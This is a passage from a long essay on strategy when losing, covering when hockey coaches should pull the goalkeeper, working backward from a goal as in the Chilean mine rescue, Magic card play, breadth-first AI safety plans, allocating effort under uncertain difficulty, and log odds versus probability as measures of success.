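| Losing team's chance of scoring in ten seconds, goalkeeper off | 1.18% | 1.97% |
| Opponents' chance of scoring in ten seconds, goalkeeper off | 2.58% | 4.30% |
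| When to act, one goal down | 5:40 left | 6:10 left |
| When to act, two goals down | 11:40 left | 13:00 left |
| When to act, three goals down | 17:50 left | 23:40 left |
| League points gained per season over never acting | 1.76 | 4.18 |

The correction raised both teams' scoring rates with the goalkeeper pulled by about two thirds, but left the rates with both goalkeepers on the ice unchanged. The decision depends on how much each rate changes when the goalkeeper leaves. In the draft, the opponents gained 3.6 extra goals for every extra goal the team scored, compared with 2.8 under the corrected rates. Pulling the goalkeeper is therefore more favorable than the draft suggested, and coaches should do it sooner. The revision kept the draft's statement that the move nearly quadruples the opponents' chance of scoring and less than doubles the team's own, but the corrected rates imply increases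 to about 6.6 and 3 times the original chances.

If a team that is two goals down scores, it should put its goalkeeper back until 6 minutes 10 seconds remain, then remove him again if it is still behind. The amount of risk to accept therefore depends on both the score and the time left, and a partial success can be a reason to become cautious again.

The best times depend heavily on the scoring rates. If every rate doubled, a team one goal down should wait until about three minutes remained before sending on the extra attacker. If every rate halved, it should do so with more than twelve minutes left. If the extra attacker were 25% less effective than the data suggest, the best time would be with about four minutes left. Waiting until the final minute would be about right only if he were 60% less effective.

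That matters because the rates come from occasions when coaches removed their goalkeepers, mostly late in games and often at moments they chose. A team that removes its goalkeeper with six minutes left may score less often, since its best attackers cannot stay on the ice throughout. Asness and Brown also assume two average teams and ignore penalties. They list a simulation by David Beaudoin and Tim Swartz that recommends that an away team one goal down remove its goalkeeper with about three minutes left, partly because waiting gives the opponents time to commit a penalty. All the studies in their survey recommend acting earlier than coaches traditionally did, so the general advice to act earlier is much better supported than the figure of 6:10.

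### Using the position of the puck

A coach can also wait to pull the goalkeeper until doing so is less dangerous. In *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, Zaman and Tan add the position of the puck to Asness and Brown's model. They assume that neither team can score for the first ten seconds if the puck starts at its own end of the rink, and that after ten seconds the puck could be anywhere. They also assume that a coach who changes his mind has to wait 60 seconds, the average time between stoppages, before the goalkeeper can return.

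| Where the puck starts | When to act, one goal down | When to act, two goals down |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' end | 9:10 left | 19:40 left |
| Middle of the rink | 5:30 left | 12:40 left |
| Own end | 0:10 left | 0:20 left |

Ten seconds of safety change the best time to pull the goalkeeper by several minutes. Being able to bring him back sooner matters even more. If he could return after 20 seconds instead of 60, a team one goal down with the puck at the opponents' end should pull him with 15 minutes left, use the safe period, and then go back to normal play. These results rest on the crude assumption that the ten seconds are safe, when opponents who win the puck can shoot the length of the rink within that time. But the advice to gamble when the downside is temporarily small doesn't depend on the exact times.

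### What coaches do

Coaches now pull the goalkeeper earlier than they used to, but still much later than recommended. According to figures from the data analyst Meghan Hall, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022), the average time left when a goalkeeper came off rose from 1:13 in the 2013–14 season to 1:37 in the 2021 season, up to 18 March, after a high of 1:46 in 2019–20. Over the same period, the share of one-goal deficits that teams erased with the goalkeeper off rose from 13.5% to 18.1%. At Asness and Brown's corrected rates, pulling the goalkeeper with 1:37 left instead of 1:13 would raise the chance of scoring next from about 12% to 15%, so the earlier timing could explain much of the improvement.

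These averages hide differences between situations. TSN (2018), the Canadian sports network, found that early in the 2018–19 season teams were pulling their goalies with about two minutes left when one goal down and three minutes left when further behind. Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies?* quotes the Edmonton Oilers' coach, Kris Knoblauch, as saying during the 2023–24 season that teams were doing so with "four to six minutes (left), depending on the score".

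Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, wrote on the league's website in January that statistics support pulling the goalie with two and a half minutes left when one goal down, rather than waiting until the final minute, and with four to four and a half minutes left when two down. He was giving advice, not measuring what teams do. Empty-net goals provide indirect evidence that teams are pulling the goalie earlier. According to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*, they made up 7.0% of all goals in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season, compared with 2.4% in 2005–06.

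The Urban Affairs article argues that coaches may have gone too far. It counts 70 Oilers games in which one side removed its goalkeeper, and that side scored a tying goal in only four of them. But a low success rate doesn't show that the move was wrong, because a team losing late in a game rarely recovers whatever it does. In about 98 minutes without a goalkeeper, the losing sides scored nine goals, compared with the four or so they would have scored at Asness and Brown's rate for normal play. They also conceded 37, considerably more than the model would predict, which is a reason to remove the goalkeeper somewhat later than with 6:10 left, but not to give up the tactic.

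Results also vary a lot between teams. In 2021–22, the Minnesota Wild and the Seattle Kraken each removed their goalkeepers 42 times, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Wild scored 18 goals and conceded 18, while the Kraken scored five and conceded 26. Some of the gap is probably luck, but the Kraken's coach, Dave Hakstol, cautioned that players usually tire after about a minute, so a team that removes its goalkeeper with three or four minutes left needs a strong second group of attackers.

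### Why they still wait

Asness and Brown suspect that coaches mostly protect their reputations. If a coach pulls the goalie with ten minutes left and a 2–0 deficit becomes a 5–0 defeat, everyone can see what he did wrong. If he waits until the last minute and loses 2–1, he can say that his team played well and was unlucky. He may get little credit even if an unusual gamble works, because people tend to put it down to luck. Skinner makes a similar point about basketball, where the strategy with the best chance of winning can also make a humiliating defeat more likely and get the coach fired.

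On this explanation, the coach may be acting sensibly for himself. The margin of defeat hardly matters to the team, but a heavy defeat hurts him more than a narrow one. He therefore takes too little risk for the team's good, unlike a leader who gambles because other people will bear the losses.

Asness and Brown also suggest that people may avoid removing the goalkeeper early because the opponents are then likely to score soon and all but settle the game, just as investors avoid selling shares at a loss. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* describes this as a reluctance to face immediate failure even when doing so improves the odds. Craig Jones resisted the same temptation when he let Ruel's creatures through. Asness and Brown also suggest that coaches or the league might prefer to keep games close because spectators enjoy them. Zaman and Tan add that the puck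 changes ends too quickly for coaches to follow the best strategy exactly, and that coaches need a reason they can give to fans, such as a restart near the opponents' goal.

Asness and Brown don't test these explanations against one another. The pattern also appears outside hockey. In American football, a team on its fourth and last attempt to gain ten yards can kick the ball away or try to keep possession. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used play-by-play data to estimate the value of each option and found that professional teams systematically departed from the better one. These teams had strong incentives to win and plenty of data, so simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

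Attitudes can change once early gambles become normal. Jared Bednar, who coached the Colorado Avalanche to the 2022 Stanley Cup Final, told The Spokesman-Review that the usual time left when a trailing team pulls its goalie had probably doubled since he began coaching in 2002. He described the prevailing view among coaches as "If they lose by three, they might as well lose by four."

### Changing style with the score

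A hockey team that removes its goalkeeper when behind and brings him back when level adjusts its risk during the game. In *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (April 2026), Anselmi and Gaujal studied how much a weaker player can gain this way. Their example is a two-game chess match in which the weaker player is more likely to lose a game than win it, whether she attacks or defends. When she attacks, she wins 45% of the time and loses 55%. When she defends, she wins 10%, loses 15% and draws 75%.

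She should attack in the first game. If she wins it, she should defend in the second, and if she loses it, she should attack again.

| Plan | Wins match | Draws match | Loses match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack twice | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Defend twice | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| Attack once and defend once, decided in advance | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| Attack, then defend only if ahead | 38% | 32% | 30% |

Only the flexible plan makes her more likely to win the match than to lose it. Her chance of winning minus her chance of losing, which Anselmi and Gaujal call the gain, is 0.08 under that plan and negative under all three fixed plans. Under the flexible plan, she takes risks only when she needs to change the score, since risk helps her then but harms her once she is ahead.

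The result depends on the value of a draw, which Anselmi and Gaujal count as halfway between a win and a loss. The flexible plan wins no more often than attacking once and defending once. Its advantage comes from turning some defeats into draws. If a draw were as bad as a defeat, the flexible plan would be no better than that fixed one, and she should adapt differently. She could defend first, then defend again if she won and attack if she drew, which would win her the match 42% of the time.

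Switching also requires a defensive style that is safe enough. Anselmi and Gaujal prove that the weaker player cannot achieve a positive gain in a match of any length if she is at least as likely to lose a game when defending as to win one when attacking. It follows that switching can't give her an advantage if no game can end in a draw. Her gain also depends on the number of games. With one pair of styles that are only slightly losing, it peaks at 0.45 in a match of 32 games.

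In a very long match, her chances depend on whether she can protect a lead. If defending guaranteed a draw, she could attack until she was one game ahead and then defend for the rest of the match, a policy Anselmi and Gaujal call *catenaccio*, after the defensive style of Italian football. Her chance of ever getting ahead is her chance of winning an attacking game divided by her chance of losing one, which here is 45/55, or 82%. But if defending loses even slightly more often than it wins, her chance of losing the match approaches 100% as the number of games grows. A weaker player should therefore usually prefer a shorter match unless she can lock in a lead, in which case a long match is better for her.

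Lambert writes that a one-goal lead no longer settles an NHL game, and that leading teams get into trouble when their safe play becomes passive. In the first 666 games of the 2025–26 season, teams won 71 times after trailing by at least two goals.

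## Finding the remaining ways to win

A losing hockey team knows it needs a goal, so its coach only has to decide how much to risk to get one. Outside sport, people may accept that they are losing and be willing to take risks, but not know what could save them. One way to find out is to start from success and reason backward.

### Working backward

The method is to describe the won position as concretely as possible, then list what must be true just before it, and what must be true just before each of those things, until the list reaches something a person can do now. If there are several ways to reach an item, each gets its own branch. Any branch that connects the present to the won position is a possible out.

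A mine rescue in Chile shows how this works. *Leadership Lessons from the Chilean Mine Rescue* (Rashid, Edmondson and Leonard, 2013) describes how more than 700,000 metric tons of rock caved in on 5 August 2010 and blocked the mine's central passage. The collapse trapped 33 men about 700 metres underground. Winning meant getting all 33 to the surface alive.

| To have this | Something like this must come first |
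|---|---|
| All 33 men on the surface | The men are alive, and a passage wide enough for a person reaches them |
| A wide passage | Rescuers clear the rock, find another opening or drill a new shaft |
| Men who survive a long wait | Food and medicine reach them through at least a narrow hole |
| A hole or shaft in the right place | Rescuers know where the men are and have a drill that can go that deep |

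The second row gives a short list of outs:

- Clear the fallen rock. At an assumed 5,000 tons a day, this would take 140 days.
- Find another opening that the collapse left usable.
- Drill a new shaft, using any of several machines.

The third out worked. In an article about a business-school case on the rescue, Utley says the team pursued several drilling and rescue strategies at once and succeeded with an unlikely technology known as "Plan B". The men came out after 69 days. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Chilean Miner Rescue*, the drilling rig came from Schramm, a Pennsylvania company, so anyone who had listed only the equipment at the mine would have missed it.

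The list explains the value of a hole too narrow to bring anyone up, though the rescuers may not have reasoned in this order. Knowledge at Wharton's *Lessons on Leadership and Teamwork from 700 Meters Below the Earth's Surface* describes a duct through which the miners sent up a note and rescuers sent down food and medicine. Working backward shows that every slow rescue needed such a duct, even though it looks like a poor substitute for a rescue shaft to someone working forward.

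Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that find sequences of actions, have made the method precise. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) call a fact a landmark if it must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. Their program starts from the goal, looks at the earliest actions that could achieve it, and notes any conditions that they all require. It then treats those conditions as new goals and repeats the process. Across eight kinds of problem, two versions of one planning program consistently ran faster when they used landmarks, sometimes dramatically. Another program ran faster on about half of the eight. The plans found with landmarks were usually slightly longer.

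One of their examples involves toy blocks. The goal is to have block C on block A and block B on block D, but at the start D is on C. Putting B on D first completes half the goal, but it wastes effort because B has to come off again before D can be moved to free C.

### A known deck

Card players have an easier search because they know what is in their decks. In *Don’t Concede Early. Play To Your Outs. Win More Magic*, Ferguson describes a game in which his opponent was about to kill him and no card in his own deck could hold off the attack for good. The opponent had seven life. Ferguson could win only if he drew Colossal Growth, which would make his creature Tolarian Terror strong enough to finish the game, and the opponent left only a small creature behind to block.

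Ferguson could have blocked the next attack with two smaller creatures together, but he expected that to leave him with one fewer draw. He sacrificed one creature at a time instead, and Colossal Growth was the third card he drew. If one copy had been among 25 undrawn cards, he would have had a 12% chance of finding it in three draws and an 8% chance in two. Surviving longer was worth the sacrifices here, unlike in Jones's game, because the winning attack did not need the creatures Ferguson lost.

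A player can know every card left in the deck and still miss an out that depends on an opponent's mistake. In another game, Ferguson had five life, faced a lethal attack and knew that the last five cards in his deck gave him almost no hope. Before attacking, his opponent used an enchantment to remove one of Ferguson's creatures. This let Ferguson use Destroy Evil, a card he had been holding that had been useless until then, to destroy the enchantment and get his creature back. He survived the attack with one life and won on his next turn.

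### When nobody knows the outs

In reply to Ladish, Joe Collman objected that people in real life, unlike Magic players, don't know their outs. He warned that something that looks like an out may not be one, and that the outs a person knows about may be a small share of those that exist. The second warning matters because playing to the outs one can think of feels like playing to all of them, even while it ruins others one hasn't noticed. Collman suggested that anyone adopting the phrase should first imagine someone repeatedly screaming at them that they will never know all their outs.

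He gave no evidence that people overlook so many options, but psychologists had found some. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, summarises experiments in which people, mostly students, listed possible solutions to realistic problems. They typically came up with two or three good ones when at least 20, and perhaps as many as 40, were worth considering. When asked afterwards how many good ideas they had missed, they guessed between 2.5 and 5. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* describes an experiment in which substantial payments improved neither the number of ideas nor their quality.

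These experiments used only two problems, and a losing position may have far fewer than 20 good options. The students' confidence is more worrying. Gettys thinks people have trouble retrieving ideas from memory, and that they also overlook those missing ideas when they judge whether their list is complete. If so, feeling that you have thought of everything is weak evidence that you have.

Training in how to define a problem led people to a wider range of solutions, especially indirect ones. When people returned to a problem after a week's rest, they mostly produced variations on their earlier ideas. Small-group discussion also produced mainly variations, and its results were much worse than the combined lists of people who had worked alone. A team looking for outs should therefore have its members write separate lists before they talk.

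Another commenter went further than Collman and concluded that people should drop the phrase. The commenter pointed out that the next few turns might "not be as devastating" as they look, which is itself an out, and that ordinary good play would then usually beat a desperate gamble. Suppose a player believes that ordinary play is certain to lose and that a gamble wins 5% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that she has misjudged the position, and ordinary play would then win half the time, ordinary play wins 10% of the time overall. She should play normally unless the gamble also does better when she is wrong. The commenter thought that only someone extremely sure of knowing all the outs should play to them, and that hardly anyone in real life is that sure. If the advice then becomes "gain knowledge about the game state", the phrase is misleading.

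The arithmetic is a good reason to distrust desperate gambles, but it doesn't require anyone to know every out. The possibility of having misjudged the position also counts as an out. Unknown outs matter most when an action would destroy them, for instance by using up every resource or turning possible allies into enemies.

Ladish had already written that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of the time looking for them. On AI risk, that could include looking for alignment strategies that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would give people more time. He wrote that people with no outs should start looking for some and not settle for the "closest best thing". In practice, he and the commenter recommend much the same work. Ladish kept the slogan because he thought too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and that this was a bigger problem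 than people coming up with dangerous ones.

### Finding a part that every plan needs

Ladish advises people who know of no complete plan to start on one part, even when the rest looks unlikely, provided that part has to go right in any plan that succeeds. Otherwise they may only be adopting a comfortable improbability, an unlikely assumption that their plan needs.

Someone working on a part that every winning plan needs doesn't have to know which plan will eventually use it. Suppose the part has a 20% chance of happening, and the rest of the plan would then succeed 2% of the time. The overall chance is 0.4%. Raising the part's chance to 40% doubles the overall chance to 0.8%, and the overall chance would also double if the rest had a 50% chance.

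The difficulty is that people tend to think their own schemes are necessary. Hoffmann and colleagues use a removal test that works outside computing too. To check whether a fact is a landmark, their program ignores every action that could bring it about, and asks whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified problem where nothing, once achieved, is ever lost. If the goal is out of reach even on those generous terms, the fact is necessary. A person can do something similar with two questions:

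1. If everything else went well, would success follow once this part was in place?
2. If everything else went well but nobody ever achieved this part, by any method, could anyone still succeed?

A part of a plan is necessary if the plan can win with it but not without it. If the plan can win either way, the part is optional, however useful it may be. If the plan can't win even with the part, it is still missing something, and testing it without the part can't show whether the part is necessary.

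The first question is needed because of an oddity in the definition. If no plan reaches the goal, every fact is true in "every successful plan", since there are none, so everything counts as a landmark. People who can't imagine any way to succeed can therefore make any project look indispensable by pointing out that success is impossible without it. To test whether a project is necessary, they first have to imagine the other obstacles gone.

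Looking at only one route causes a different mistake. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, a traveller can go from city A to city D through E or by a longer road through B and C. A program that considers only the quickest route will list E as a necessary stop. The removal test corrects this error because the traveller can still reach D through B and C when E is removed.

The wording of the second question also matters. In Chile, some passage to the surface was necessary, but no particular drill was. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) calls a set of alternatives like this, at least one of which must come true, a disjunctive landmark. The maker of one drill could truthfully have said that the men would die without a passage, but that would have been a reason to use some drill, not necessarily his.

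Passing the test isn't enough to make something worth working on. The miners needed air, but sending more would have achieved nothing if they already had plenty. A project that fails the test can still be worthwhile. Plan B would have failed because another drill might have got through, yet it brought the men out. Ladish's rule is useful to people who can't tell which route will succeed, but if everyone had followed only that rule, the rescuers would have kept the miners fed and never started on a shaft.

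### Preparing for outs nobody can name

Some outs are impossible to list in advance, as Ferguson's game shows. A commenter on Ladish's post thought this was the normal situation in AI safety. Someone with known outs can say that a particular move will win if a particular card comes, but the plans the commenter found most promising were more like the advice "when you don't know where the bugs are, tidy up your codebase". Tidying a program's code may not fix any bug, but it makes every bug easier to find and repair.

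The same commenter argued that people can often tell which of two plans is saner even when both seem certain to fail. Nobody in the discussion tested this, but if it is right, people can use good general practice to choose between plans when estimates of the odds don't help.

Many small possibilities can add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 20 unforeseen openings, each with an independent 2% chance of appearing. The chance that at least one appears is 33%. A group that could use only two of the 20 would have about a 4% chance of getting one it could use, while a group that could use ten would have an 18% chance. Neither group needs to know beforehand what the openings are. If there are no such openings, being ready for them doesn't help.

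Readiness partly means having something to spare. Ferguson won because he was still in the game and still held a card with no apparent use. An organisation could keep money in reserve or have staff who can change projects quickly. Readiness also requires accurate information, since people who have convinced themselves that their current plan is working may not notice a better one. A reader of Ladish's post added that it was better to face the likelihood of defeat early, because an opening might come in the middle of a crisis, when people who had avoided thinking about the danger would be panicking for the first time.

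Almost any activity can pass for general preparation, so people should check whether it is. One way is to imagine several very different openings and ask how the activity would help with each. An activity that helps with only one is a bet on that opening, and people should judge it as a bet.

### Breadth-first plans

Those who know some possible outs can prepare for several at once. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens (2026) criticises what he calls depth-first plans, which try to make AI safe through a sequence of steps. Each step works only under some condition, and if any condition is false, the whole plan fails. He counts eight such conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan, which he considered the best from a leading AI company, and says there are more. One is that AI capabilities improve without large, sudden jumps. If each of the eight had an independent 90% chance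 of being true, the chance of all eight being true would be 43%.

In a breadth-first plan, the parts depend on different conditions. Action X works if condition A is true. Action Y works even if A is false, but needs condition B. Action Z works if both are false, but needs condition C. If any one action is enough and the conditions are independent, with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, then

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

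A depth-first plan that needs all three conditions succeeds with probability *a* × *b* × *c*.

| Chance of each condition | Plan that needs all three | Plan that needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% |

If one action has a 10% chance of success, adding two more like it raises the overall chance to about 27%. This assumes that pursuing all three makes none of them less likely to work, which may be false when they compete for money or people.

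Dickens also wants breadth within each part of a plan, though he thinks it matters most at the top level, where the alternatives account for the most probability. He sees some breadth in Google's plan, which first tries to keep a model from pursuing bad goals and then to limit the harm if it pursues them anyway. He says that writing plans this way makes the biggest holes easier to find and shows which paths depend on the fewest conditions. He adds in a footnote that the chance of all the conditions holding matters more than their number. A path with three independent conditions, each 90% likely, succeeds 73% of the time, so it is better than a path with one condition that is 50% likely.

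The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the actions succeed or fail independently. Suppose each of three actions still has a 10% chance, but all of them need a shared condition that is 20% likely. If the condition holds, each action independently works half the time. The chance that at least one succeeds then drops from 27.1% to 17.5%. The shared condition is a necessary part in Ladish's sense. Doubling its chance to 40% would raise the chance of success to 35%, while adding more actions of the same kind could never raise it above 20%.

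One reader doubted that a breadth-first plan for AI safety was possible. The reader argued that if AI could become vastly superhuman in a single short training run without warning, humanity would be lost whatever it did. Otherwise, people would have to build a chain of AI systems in which each reliably aligned the next. On this view, every plan that could work depends on building that chain, so there is little to diversify. Dickens's flowchart of plans is a rough answer, and he says he doesn't know whether it is accurate.

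The actions also must not interfere with one another. Another reader of Dickens's post favoured measures that take few resources and don't interfere with anything else, such as publishing stories about well-behaved AI for future models to learn from, because many unlikely measures of this sort might together make success likely. But a commenter on Ladish's post imagined 100 people without shared leadership all playing to their outs, and expected many of them to work against one another. If three groups each have a 10% chance of success and one group's action halves the chances of the other two, the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 27% to 19%.

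## Dividing effort between ways to win and smaller gains

People who know of several outs still have to decide where to put their time and money. They could work on one part of an unlikely plan, look for a second plan, or make a smaller improvement that will almost certainly work. If only winning counts, they can compare all these options by how much each unit of effort adds to the chance of overall success. A project that adds 0.5 percentage points and takes five person-years adds 0.1 points per person-year. A project that adds 0.2 points and takes one person-year is a better use of time, even though it adds less in total.

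### Plans with several necessary parts

Suppose a plan succeeds only if all its parts do. One part works with probability *p*₁, the others all work with probability *r*, and the two are independent, so the plan's chance is *p*₁ × *r*. If extra effort raises the first part's chance to *p*₂, the plan's chance becomes *p*₂ × *r*, and

gain in the chance of success = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *r*

If the rest of a plan has a 5% chance of working, raising one part's chance from 10% to 20% adds only half a percentage point to the whole plan's chance of success.

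If the parts aren't independent, *r* should be the chance that the others work in the cases where the extra effort rescues this one. That can be lower than their overall chance of working, since a part that fails without help may be failing because of bad circumstances that could make the other parts fail too.

Suppose the residents of a town want a railway station. They need planning permission (a 60% chance), money (50%) and a promise from the rail company that its trains will stop there. A volunteer who knows the planning rules could raise the chance of permission to 90%. If the company has refused for good, that work adds nothing to the chance of getting a station, even if it looks like progress. If there is a 2% chance that the company will change its mind, the work adds 0.3 percentage points. Raising that 2% to 4% would add 0.6 points, so a volunteer who could do either should argue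 with the company.

If the company has already agreed, the same planning work adds 15 percentage points. Suppose the residents could instead lobby for a special law that would provide both the permission and the money, with a 3% chance of success. The ordinary plan would work anyway in 30% of cases, so lobbying adds only 2.1 points. The modest improvement beats the long shot here because it helps in many of the situations that are still possible. In 15% of all cases, the money arrives and the volunteer's work secures a permission that the council would otherwise have refused.

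The formula also shows that improving the stronger part of a plan adds less to the overall chance than improving the weaker part by the same amount. If a plan needs two parts to succeed, with chances of 90% and 10%, its overall chance is 9%. Adding five percentage points to the stronger part raises that to 9.5%, while adding them to the weaker part raises it to 13.5%. Working on the stronger part is better only if a point there takes less than a ninth of the effort of a point on the weaker part.

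### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Researchers rarely have a list of a problem's parts and their chances. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models one-off problems of this kind, such as building an economical fusion reactor. In this model, as in the earlier explanation of the success curve, people solve a problem only once their effort reaches its difficulty *D*, a fixed level that nobody knows beforehand.

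The model treats beliefs about *D* as roughly flat on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*. The chance that *z* units of effort are enough is then

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Every doubling of effort within the range adds the same amount to the chance of success. One extra unit of effort adds about 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)), which shrinks as total effort *z* grows and as the range of plausible difficulties, from *x* to *y*, widens.

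*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that people easily overlook the effect of the range of possible difficulties. Suppose the rest of the world will spend 1,000 person-years on a problem and a new group could add 100.

| What the group believes about the effort required | Chance that its 100 person-years decide the result |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1,050 person-years | 100% |
| Between 100 and 10,000 | 2.1% |
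| Between 10 and 100,000 | 1.0% |

All three beliefs have about the same middle value, but a group that plans around a single best guess will think that everything depends on its work. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* instead recommends "a kind of moderate fatalism", in which people expect that their work probably won't decide the result, but do it anyway if the small chance that it will is worth the effort.

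A wide range can sometimes help. The same essay describes someone with a fixed budget whose only goal is to complete one project. Project A will certainly cost slightly less than the budget, while project B will cost the same on average but might cost far more or far less. Project A is the right choice. But if both averages were slightly above the budget, A would be sure to fail and B would be the only out. A trailing team can gain from a wider spread of results for the same reason.

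Failure so far also changes the odds. With the widest range in the table, 1,000 person-years without success rule out all the easier possibilities and raise the chance that the next 100 succeed from 1.0% to 2.1%. This assumes that the problem has a solution. If there was an even chance at the start that it had none, the failure raises that chance to two in three, and the next 100 person-years have only a 0.7% chance of success.

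People also have to divide their effort between approaches to the same problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can think up new approaches, at a cost, and has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them. A failure may mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, and the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

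An example with invented numbers shows why. Each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year on a sound approach succeeds 50% of the time if the problem is easy and 5% of the time if it is hard. After a failed year, the chance that the first approach is sound drops to 42%, so a new one is more promising. If the new one also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach. The chance that the first approach is sound then rises to 43%. After enough failures, an abandoned approach is almost as promising as a new one, and returning to it saves the work of inventing another.

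### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who choose between causes also want to know what an extra dollar or an extra person will achieve. Many of those in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, estimate this from a cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written for people choosing careers, defines the three so that they multiply together:

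- Importance, or scale: good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability, or solvability: percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness: percent increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra person or dollar. Neglectedness can vary enormously between causes. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on fighting factory farming, so the percentage increase from an extra dollar is more than a thousand times larger for fighting factory farming.

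For an all-or-nothing problem, "percent of the problem solved" has to mean percentage points added to the chance of solving it. This is easy to forget because the 80,000 Hours framework gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction. Equal scores are reasonable for malaria, where a tenth fewer cases means roughly a tenth less suffering. But they are wrong for a bill that needs a majority, since a certain tenth of the votes needed may be worthless, while a 10% chance of getting them all is worth a tenth as much as passing the law.

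80,000 Hours also expects returns to diminish, most likely logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first. *Against neglectedness* argues that this hardly matters for "clustered value problems", such as eradicating a disease, where most of the benefit comes only when the work is finished. Somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so each hour of the necessary work is worth as much as any other.

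That is true when people know how much work is necessary. When they have very little idea, the Global Priorities Project's model gives logarithmic returns even though the payoff is all-or-nothing, and working on something neglected is good advice. The advice fails when the estimate is narrower and returns are S-shaped. Suppose a problem will certainly take between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years, and only ten have gone into it. Ten more would double the total but leave no chance of success. If 2,000 had already gone into it, ten more would increase the total by only 0.5% but add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success. The framework's neglectedness score would be 200 times higher in the first situation.

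Set-up costs have a similar effect. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes finding animal-welfare problems that seemingly nobody was working on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents that people feed to pet snakes. He first saw this neglect as an advantage but later decided it was also a disadvantage, because anyone taking up a new cause has to pay to set up the work. A comment on the piece proposes measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size. A large sum can cover the set-up costs, while small sums spread over several neglected causes may never do so.

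Careless definitions can also make a cause look better than it is. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to back-of-the-envelope estimates of this kind, describes a trick called the "cause-stuffing pump". Someone adds enormous, neglected and nearly hopeless problems to the definition of a cause, which makes it 1,000 times as important. They then assume, following a common rule of thumb, that tractability falls by at most a factor of 100. The cause now looks at least ten times better, although the next dollar will pay for the same work. People who describe their project as part of saving the world can make this mistake innocently if they count the full value of the win without asking how much of it their part can affect.

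Multiplying separate averages can also mislead. In another example from *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a coin toss decides which of two puzzles is in a box. One pays $1,000, but a person has less than a 0.1% chance of solving it. The other pays $1, and the person will almost certainly solve it. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that hardly anyone can solve. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success of about 50% gives $250 instead. If success matters most in the situations where effort achieves least, people need to estimate the value of success and the effect of effort together.

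### Log odds as a yardstick

Ladish took the aim of maximising the log odds of success from Yudkowsky. This aim can conflict with maximising the probability of success when people are unsure how likely success was to begin with.

Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to be in a hard world, where the chance of success is 0.1%, or an easier one, where it is 50%. One project would raise the chance in the hard world to 0.4%, and another would raise the chance in the easier world to 60%.

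| | Project for the hard world | Project for the easier world |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the world where it helps | 0.3 points, or 2.0 bits | 10 points, or 0.58 bits |
| Average gain in probability | 0.15 points | 5 points |
| Average gain in log odds | 1.0 bit | 0.29 bits |

If success is all that matters, the project for the easier world is better. It would raise the overall chance of success from 25.05% to 30.05%, while the other project would raise it only to 25.2%. Converting these overall chances to log odds gives the same ranking, with gains of 0.36 bits and 0.01 bits. The ranking reverses only when someone converts each world's chance to log odds before averaging, because the step from 0.1% to 0.4% then counts for as much as a step from 50% to 80%. With a single starting chance there is nothing to average, so probability and log odds give the same ranking.

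A commenter on Ladish's post suggests that playing to one's outs can satisfy the axioms of expected utility in ways that the log-odds approach can't. These axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, are conditions for consistent choice between gambles. If survival and extinction are the only outcomes, the axioms imply that only the overall chance of survival matters. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives 0.55% overall, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the coin toss has average log odds of about −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the flat 0.5%, so someone maximising average log odds would choose the smaller chance of survival.

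The same person might also refuse to learn how the coin landed, even though knowing can't make survival less likely and might help them plan. Before finding out, they have a 0.55% chance of survival, or −7.5 bits. Afterwards they will have either a 0.1% or a 1% chance, an average of −8.3 bits, so finding out looks like a loss.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple reason for using expected utility, which is that a good rule should weigh every outcome in proportion to its probability. Some philosophers, including Stefánsson, reject part of the standard theory, so a rule isn't necessarily wrong because it breaks the axioms. But someone who wanted to maximise average log odds would still have to explain why we should turn down a coin toss that improves the overall chance of survival.

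Log odds remain useful for describing progress. Two researchers who disagree about whether a problem has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of being solved may still agree that a new result multiplies the odds by four. They can discuss the result without settling which estimate is right.

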